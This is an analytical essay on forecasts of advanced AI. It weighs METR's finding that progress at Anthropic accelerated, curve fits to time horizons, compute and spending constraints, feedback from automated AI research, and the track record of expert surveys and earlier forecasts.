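METR's November report on Anthropic found that progress was running at about twice its earlier pace and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The pace on the benchmark index was 1.9x, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a total of about 1.7x. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a figure that high by November had been less than 4%.

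They responded by filtering the model, keeping only the simulated histories in which AI sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. They also made several simpler extrapolations. All of these forecast a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the automated coder. It is reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI.

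| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of uplift, extended exponentially | mid 2028 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if software alone can drive an explosion | some time in 2027 |

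In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, every author expected one in 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. Lifland said his median had been about 2030, as quoted by thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Filtering is a sensible way to update a model when the new evidence is within the range the model expected. Here the evidence was in the outermost 4% of its predictions, so the February date comes from surviving histories that all have unusual parameters. If the model has the wrong structure, filtering its parameters will not fix it. Lifland and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of what caused the failure but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. Adding a second condition, that AI had sped up progress 1.2 times in May, pushed the dates later, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than in a typical surviving history.

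The 1.7x is uncertain. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x for the overall pace puts AI's contribution between 1.24x and 2.6x. The low end is barely above the 1.2x that the forecasters use for May. The 80% is also METR's guess. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the report's conclusions but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Cotra, who now works at METR, wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

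Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind about what followed from them. He explains why in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), suggesting that extra compute for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as a large part of the explanation, but companies spend most of their research compute on other things. If AI accounted for only half of the extra 0.9, its contribution would be about 1.45x. Naam extends his criticism of METR's chart to the original *AI 2027* scenario, which he thinks greatly overstates the length of research tasks that AI can complete.

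In the AI Futures Model, the milestone closest to transformative AI is top-expert-dominating AI, which matches or beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It comes after the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, neither of which is transformative AI. The forecasters give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's report is about automating AI research and provides no evidence on this later step. People who expect this step to take a long time usually argue that AI developers will have to collect data in fields outside AI, which could be slow however good the AI researchers are. The model, however, treats the step as another milestone of AI research, so any acceleration in research brings it closer. thezvi, who thinks recursive improvement would follow soon after a superhuman researcher, puts the chance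 of that researcher arriving in 2027 at a little under 50%.

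## Whether the trends will continue

The simulations and the simpler extrapolations both assume that compute, algorithmic efficiency or task length will keep growing. Measurements of past growth can't show that it will continue, because very different curves can fit the same data and diverge only later.

Suppose that the best model today has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and that the horizon has been doubling every four months. An exponential curve keeps doubling at that rate. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, looks almost exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 160 hours, its formula is

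horizon = 160 / (1 + 9 × 2^(−*t*/4))

where *t* is the number of months from today.

| Date | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 15 minutes | 17 minutes |
| One year ago | 2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Today | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| In one year | 128 hours | 75 hours |
| In two years | 1,024 hours | 140 hours |
| In three years | 8,192 hours | 157 hours |

Before today, the exponential and logistic curves are never more than about 11% apart. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so a forecaster could not use measurements like these to tell which curve is right. Three years from now, the exponential gives a horizon of about four working years and the logistic gives slightly less than a working month. A forecaster who prefers one of them needs an argument about what has been causing the growth and whether those causes will last.

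### Curves fitted to time horizons

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential because it fits well with only two parameters. Across twelve frontier models its R² is at least 0.96, while linear and hyperbolic curves fit badly. They thought a curve with more parameters would be more likely to overfit so few points. Because the data showed no sign of levelling off, they also considered it "essentially impossible" to predict whether or when a plateau would come. METR adds on its results page that small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons to distrust any fitted ceiling, but they don't show that growth has no ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in calculating the horizons, so the growth appears only when someone plots the results against time.

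Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, is 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they concede that this comparison isn't fair. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while they minimise errors in the horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the newest models. Their curve also has an extra parameter, and they tested it only on the data they had fitted it to.

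Newer models have exceeded the ceiling implied by this particular curve. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, which this one places in mid-2025. The best models then had horizons of about two hours on METR's first suite, so the ceiling should be about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours in the month the paper appeared. Even Barry's corrected figure of seven to nine hours is about twice the ceiling.

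Ge and colleagues also offer a model in which a system's horizon depends on its base ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, and each follows its own logistic curve. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to do so in June 2026. They prove that a product of several such curves, with evenly spaced inflection points, keeps growing rapidly until the last one levels off. A long exponential trend could therefore come from a succession of technologies that each plateau, and it would end when researchers stopped finding new ones.

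This model and METR's exponential give similar horizons until about July 2026, when the model predicts a plateau. METR has added no model to its chart since May, so the chart can't be used to test that prediction. The best evidence is METR's report in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau beginning in the summer. The more general claim that growth depends on new technologies could still be true, because the next one may already have arrived.

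The main argument for faster-than-exponential growth, which Kwa and colleagues also make, is that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must bend upwards before anyone builds it. But this argument assumes that AGI will arrive, so it can't be evidence for AGI's arrival, and it doesn't establish when the trend would start to bend. Kwa and colleagues expect agent training and the automation of AI research to steepen the trend, and limits on compute to flatten it.

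### Moore's law and Cotra's forecast

Cotra's biological anchors forecast faces a similar objection from nostalgebraist. As Scott Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten, the objection is that the elaborate model mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law, here meaning the steady fall in the price of computing, will continue indefinitely. If it does, developers will eventually have enough compute for any requirement, even simulating hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

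Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date if Moore's law continues. He also thinks AGI is on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. But he grants nostalgebraist's broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak parameters. nostalgebraist had mentioned, almost as an aside, that little evidence supported Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. That forecast turned out to be her largest error. She expected gains of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's estimate is about 200%.

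The comparison with a meteor understates the risk to the forecast. Meteor strikes are very unlikely, whereas most people expect the price of computing to stop falling at some point, and the forecast date depends heavily on when it does. In the simplified version of Cotra's model described earlier, a dollar buys a thousand times as much compute in 2050 as in 2025. If prices stopped falling in 2025, effective compute in 2050 would be a thousandth of what the model projects. Better algorithms would take about 27 more years to make up the difference, which would move the median from 2050 to the late 2070s.

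A slowdown in Moore's law would matter less to forecasts for the next few years. Over three years, chips that improve 1.4x annually provide less than a threefold gain, while training compute growing 4x a year rises 64-fold. Most of that growth comes from companies buying more chips and running them for longer, so short-term forecasts depend more on continued spending than on better chips.

### Money, chips and power

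According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. If that spending kept growing 4x a year, it would reach $160 billion a year by late 2027, $640 billion by late 2028 and $2.6 trillion by late 2029, which is about a twelfth of the American economy. Growth at that rate will very probably end within three or four years, unless AI has by then made the economy much larger.

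*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, cites revenue growth of around 3x a year for AI companies, with Anthropic as an exception, but notes that external investment pays for most of their spending. It also cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Investors may be willing to wait for growth, but they can also change their minds quickly. Basil Halperin, one of the paper's authors, describes the limit on investment as running out of GDP, meaning that productivity may grow too slowly to pay for ever larger investments in AI research.

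Chip supply is another limit. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and that the total computing power of all the chips sold rose 2.6x in a year. A company can expand faster than that only by taking a larger share. If a company with a tenth of the world's total grew its capacity 4x a year, it would own every AI chip in just over five years. Manufacturers can sometimes increase output very quickly. Broadcom, which makes chips to Google's designs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled. But part of that rise came from a change to a more powerful chip, and one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

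Data centres also need electricity and land. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers have abandoned projects worth $85 billion over three years. That total, for the whole industry, is about two years of Anthropic's compute spending at its present rate, so opposition has so far redirected construction more than it has stopped it.

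If spending levelled off, cheaper computing alone would increase training compute by perhaps 1.4x to 1.5x a year. Algorithmic progress might slow too, because researchers need compute for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would follow. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves through experiments, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. After a while, efficiency therefore grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. Both factors then follow compute, so

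growth in horizon = *k* × growth in research compute

where *k* is a constant and both growth rates are logarithmic. If compute growth falls from 4x a year to 2x, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, a horizon that doubled every four months will double every eight.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one consequence of the model, that the horizon should follow a straight line against compute on logarithmic axes when the algorithm stays the same. They used Llama and Qwen model families whose members differ mainly in size. A single slope for all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after they corrected for the balance between parameters and training data. The trend flattened slightly for the largest models. They inferred most of the horizons from ordinary benchmarks and don't consider the evidence decisive.

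OpenAI's own spending projections show compute growth slowing from about 2028. When applied to these projections, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is greater for harder milestones because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

Progress since then has made the nearer milestone less vulnerable to a slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of twelve hours in February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of one month. At four months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon about 15 months later, in 2027, before OpenAI expected growth to slow. The recent rate also casts doubt on the constant *k*. In the years the model covers, OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate, but since 2024 horizons have grown much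 faster than compute. Either something other than compute now drives a large part of the growth in horizons, or developers have been getting a temporary boost.

### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

The argument for a temporary boost is that developers could enlarge the reinforcement learning stage enormously with little extra compute, because post-training took so little until late 2024. They can do this only until the stage takes up a large share of the run. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows 20x a year while the total grows 4x, its share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two, and it would fill the entire run before the end of the third. From then on it could grow only as fast as total compute.

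The starting share has some empirical basis, but the 20x rate is illustrative. At 10x a year the boost would last about five years, and at 100x about 17 months. There is little public data on which rate is closest. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data, said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This shows how quickly developers changed their priorities, but the figures are shares of one supplier's work, not of compute. Trainers also have to build a detailed practice environment for each kind of task, such as navigating a bank's website, and the manager said that models don't generalise well from these.

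Developers also let reasoning models use more compute on each task, which researchers call test-time or inference scaling. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this has been the main driver of recent progress and expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027. If he is right, growth should return to roughly its earlier pace once developers can no longer keep multiplying the compute per task.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, agrees that test-time scaling probably caused the recent speed-up but expects further gains from it. Some methods improve a model's answers only up to the amount of compute per task that it used in training. Other methods, which Tillman says developers are still learning to use, keep improving the answers well beyond that amount. Tillman expects those gains to grow as models get better at managing long contexts and working in groups. This is a prediction about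 research that hasn't happened yet, but it shows that whether the trend continues depends on more than the share of compute going to reinforcement learning.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues thought that training models to act as agents could be a one-time gain from easy improvements, but would more probably raise the growth rate above the 2019–2024 trend. Results since then favour the second possibility. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with a period that already included the first reasoning models, and still found an acceleration. Growth could yet slow in 2027. If horizons double every four months for one more year and every seven months after that, going from 16 hours to a working year would take about 40 months, compared with 28 months if they keep doubling every four months.

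### AI that speeds up AI research

Even if compute growth slows, AI systems that do AI research could keep progress going. The question is whether this feedback can sustain itself, which Cunningham and colleagues define as accelerating progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. A better algorithm produces a more capable system, the system adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. They multiply the strengths of these steps:

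return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency

Each factor is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If the product of the factors exceeds 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one, and if it is below 1, the rounds get smaller.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about 3x a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the last factor at 6.5 from past models. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

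Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how much capability adds to research effort, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefits of AI for engineers were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to 9% per point, too little for a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is lower, because staff probably overestimate their gains and labour is only one input to research. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

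The 15% threshold is itself uncertain, because it depends on the disputed growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Keeping their other values gives these thresholds:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2x a year | 24% |
| 3x a year | 15% |
| 10x a year | 7% |

Epoch AI's review of the subject gives 10x as its best guess, and at that value 9% a point would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. That result also depends on the fourfold speed-up being real, since a twofold speed-up gives only about 4% a point, and on research effort having grown only 3x a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing faster, which would raise the threshold. The public data can't settle whether the loop sustains itself.

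A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still bring dates forward. At 9% a point, the product of the three factors is about 0.6, so an algorithmic gain eventually leads to a further gain 60% as large, then one 36% as large, and so on, for a total of about two and a half times the original gain. An acceleration like the one METR found at Anthropic is therefore possible without an explosion, although the rate would fall again if compute and staff stopped growing.

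Naam is more sceptical, concluding in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the calculation above, a shortfall that large corresponds to a speed-up of only 1.3x to 1.6x since early 2025, well below what Anthropic's staff report but within the range of some outside estimates. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

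Many people in the industry think recursive self-improvement has begun. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening", and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. The strongest evidence for this view goes beyond coding to research decisions. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices with Claude's. Models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

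Several things could weaken the loop as it speeds up. AI may greatly improve one part of training but not another. If two necessary steps each use half the compute, eliminating the compute for one only halves the total. Experiments also need compute, however good the ideas are. Transformer argues that data could be a limit too. AI systems can write endless mathematics problems and keep the ones whose answers check out, but many kinds of work offer no such check, and AI may need new methods to learn them from few examples. This matters a great deal for the timelines premise because a system could become far better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at running a business or a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues expect tasks that are easy to check to accelerate before there is a broad acceleration.

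The dispute over scale-dependent algorithms also matters for the loop, because part of the measured progress would disappear if training runs stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, when the size of their runs has hardly changed, so growth in compute adds little to their figures. If he is right about how they measure, this is a reasonable defence of the companies' internal figures, but a weaker one of the published estimates, which cover years when training runs grew enormously. Davidson wants the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

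### Deliberate pauses

Developers may also choose to slow down. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more tests. It then released Astra, although the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

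A pause of a few weeks moves a forecast by a few weeks at most. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, argues that companies won't voluntarily hold back for much longer than that, because each week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. A long slowdown would probably require governments to impose it on every leading company at once.

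Such a slowdown would affect a claim that transformative AI will be built by 2030 more than a claim that it will be possible by then. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that it will be possible by then, and a 20% chance that governments would in that case stop anyone from building it by then, the chance that someone builds it is 40%. A ban on large training runs would affect both claims, because it would also delay the research that makes such systems possible. The AI Futures Project's medians leave out deliberate slowdowns, so anyone who uses them to estimate the risk of a catastrophe has to add a probability for political action, which can't be derived from trends in compute or task length.

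## Expert panels and the record of earlier forecasts

Many published dates for advanced AI come from surveys of thousands of AI specialists, from practised forecasters, and from forecasting sites that anyone can join. Respondents rarely explain their reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether they based their answers on a trend. A few older forecasts did state their inputs, some of which can now be compared with what happened.

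### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, inviting people who had recently published in leading conferences and journals. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asks a smaller group about the full automation of labour, which is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption.

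Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. The table's 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and its 2024 figures come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 2022 sample size comes from the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

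| Survey taken | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2023 the dates from the two questions were 69 years apart. The gap looks like an effect of wording, because it is hard to see which occupation would remain if machines could do every task. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after several about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about those jobs may have made full automation seem further off. The word "occupation" may also have made some people think of physical work they hadn't considered when asked about tasks, or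 they may have taken the question to be about adoption despite its wording.

A smaller change of wording doubled the expected wait for HLMI. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their combined answers put the 50% point 17 years away. It asked the other half for the probability after a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The published estimate of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight, because nobody knows which is more accurate. Answers also varied with respondents' background. In 2016, Asian respondents expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

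Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast of the wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and their forecast of the wait for full automation fell from 142 to 93. Both waits fell by a little over a third, although the forecast dates moved by 13 and 48 years. It looks as if researchers felt, after the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4, that everything was closer, and shortened each wait in proportion. Revising an estimated growth rate could have had the same effect, but if researchers had been working from a growth rate, their answers to the two questions should have been closer together to begin with.

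AI Impacts came closest to asking respondents for their reasons when it asked about past progress. For each of five inputs, respondents estimated how much progress the field would have lost if the previous decade had seen only half as much of that input. They expected the largest loss from halving the fall in the price of computing, and the smallest from halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress. The differences were modest, and Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. They also noticed suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100%, which suggests that some respondents misread the question. The answers concern past progress and don't show how respondents arrived at 2047.

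The respondents may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its latest survey, and 10% replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Their views seem to differ from those of other researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

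The gap between insiders and the public is even wider. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's employees see unreleased systems, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously, but they also chose to work there and have a financial stake in the company's success, which may bias them.

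### The LEAP panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament whose answers Hadshar put into Cotra's model. It now surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It uses a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

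The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the 50% point in the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because it treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast. The result is close to Carlsmith's 65% by 2070, though his target was easier to reach.

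The question asked panelists whether more than half of them would agree that AGI existed, because no outside authority can settle the matter. Strictly speaking, they were forecasting the panel's judgment. The Institute had earlier asked a similar question, about which of several scenarios the world of 2030 would most resemble, and first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, it responded to criticism from titotal by changing the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the "rapid" scenario. An expert could think rapid progress unlikely and still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it had happened.

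The panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, which the AI Impacts respondents did not do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. On whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, the median was 60%, but Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. Panelists who agree on a number may disagree about why. Some attributed high company valuations and data centre construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without extra staff.

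The survey's time-horizon forecasts can be checked against a measured trend. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling about every seven months, roughly the rate METR measured over the whole period since 2019. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, the horizon would exceed six hours by the end of 2026. But the same experts did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, which implies a doubling about every twenty months. No trend that METR has fitted is that slow, so the experts either expected a sharp slowdown or had not worked out the growth rate their answers implied. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, nearly the level the median expert had expected at the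 end of the year.

Metaculus combines the forecasts of everyone who takes part. According to Sarma and colleagues, its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Carlsmith gives a median of 2038 for April 2021. Either the forecasters brought the date forward by three decades in about a year, or the two figures come from questions with different criteria. Metaculus has to settle its questions eventually, so it defines AGI by a list of concrete tests. Sarma and colleagues think this makes its dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. Metaculus users have a good record on short-term, well-specified questions, but that is weak evidence of skill on a question that takes decades to resolve.

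Sarma and colleagues also mention an older analysis, based on limited data, which found that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The AI Impacts forecasts began well outside that range, at 45 years in 2016, but later fell within it, at 24 years and then 18. If the forecast is still about 18 years in the next survey or two, the predicted date will be moving back about a year for every year that passes, which would strengthen the older finding.

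### Cotra's growth rates and what happened

Cotra's 2020 forecast is easier to check than any survey because she built her date from growth rates that other people later measured. In his review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says she expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, and that it has grown 10.7x a year. The second figure comes from Epoch AI and is the product of 3.6x annual growth in training compute and 3.0x in algorithmic efficiency.

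The first figure may be a mistake, since it is the same as Epoch AI's number for training compute alone. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply slower growth. If spending and the computation a dollar buys both double every two and a half years, each grows 1.3x a year. With another 1.3x from algorithms, effective compute grows about 2.3x a year. The table shows how long it takes to close a gap of six orders of magnitude at each rate.

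| Growth in effective compute | Source | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 | about 17 |
| 3.6x | Alexander's figure for her forecast | 11 |
| 10.7x | Epoch AI's later measurements | 6 |

Even if Alexander's 3.6x is right, Cotra's forecast was too low by a factor of three each year. Algorithmic efficiency accounts for a factor of 2.3 and physical compute for the remaining 1.3. Alexander thinks Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing but left out the growth in the length of training runs.

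Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She also cited software for a standard set of optimisation problems, where the time needed on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for two decades. She then used her judgment to lengthen the halving time, because both results came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks that many researchers could work on directly. Nobody could optimise directly for a transformative model that did not exist, so any gains would have to carry over from other work. She also thought that such a model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision and language. Her final figure of about 30% a year corresponds to a halving time of 32 months, twice the one Hernandez and Brown measured.

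This adjustment made the forecast worse, but it accounts for just under a third of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Had Cotra kept the 16-month halving time, she would have forecast efficiency gains of 1.7x a year, against Epoch AI's estimate of 3x. The rest of the shortfall comes from using image classifiers to predict progress in language models. Cotra had warned that there was "massive room for judgment" here, that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and that some readers would want to adjust the figure the other way. The 3x is itself uncertain because efficiency studies vary widely, though most of them find gains above her 1.3x.

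Alexander concludes that correcting the growth rates alone would have produced a forecast that looked prescient six years later, and cites the 2025 re-run of Davidson's model as giving a date of about 2030. But in that re-run, the new growth rates alone gave a date of late 2034, and the rest of the shift came from a new judgment.

Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to 2040. Alexander supposes that it is earlier now but gives no figure. He describes the original date as no longer plausible, judging it against other current forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Measurements have shown that two of Cotra's inputs were too low, but 2050 could still be right if the compute requirement turns out to be much higher than she assumed.

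### AI 2027 after one year

The AI Futures Project published a scenario with many dated predictions in April 2025, and in early 2026 it graded those for 2025. For each quantitative prediction, it calculated the pace of progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 50% means progress was half as fast as predicted. It averaged these values within categories and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method, and summarised the result as about 65%.

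If the rest of the scenario also unfolded at 65% of the predicted pace, every interval after its publication in April 2025 would be 1.54 times as long. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At the slower pace, this would happen 32 to 49 months after publication, from December 2027 to May 2029. The group expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so its adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030. By August 2026 Kokotajlo put the pace at about 75%. Without the adjustment for slower growth, that pace would put the dates between August 2027 and November 2028.

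The scenario's writers also chose how to grade it. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned compute, so they weighted the predictions by category to keep compute from dominating. This gave 65%, compared with a simple average of 75% and a median of 84%. At 84%, superintelligence would arrive in June 2028, eleven months earlier than at 65%. The weighting made the scenario look worse, so there is little reason to suspect that they chose it to flatter themselves. Their grades for the qualitative predictions leave more room for doubt. They judged most of these to be on schedule, including one that, as they acknowledged, had already come true when they published. They also recorded misses, such as the prediction that the top American company would have a lead of three to nine months, when the real lead was two months at most.

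The graded predictions cover quantities such as compute, revenue and benchmark scores. None of them tests the dramatic steps in the scenario, in which automated research speeds up progress many times over. Progress at 65% of the predicted pace in 2025 could be followed by such a speedup in 2028 or by none at all.

The group's dates have moved both later and earlier since the scenario came out. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the group's change in views more to better modelling than to new evidence. In March 2026 the group moved its medians about a year and a half earlier, partly because of new data from METR. The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to the views of researchers it respected at AI companies, who still expected automated research sooner than it did. Its forecast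 therefore depends partly on the same sort of expert opinion that the surveys collect.

Other forecasters changed direction too. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why its author lowered his estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research before 2028. He had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, but it did not happen. He accepted that steady growth in METR's time horizons might raise the chance for 2033, but did not think this outweighed the disappointing progress in 2025. A year later, the AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply earlier in response to METR's report on Anthropic.

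### Forecasts of benchmarks

Forecasts of test scores can be checked within a year or two, so more of them can be compared with results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey of its panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

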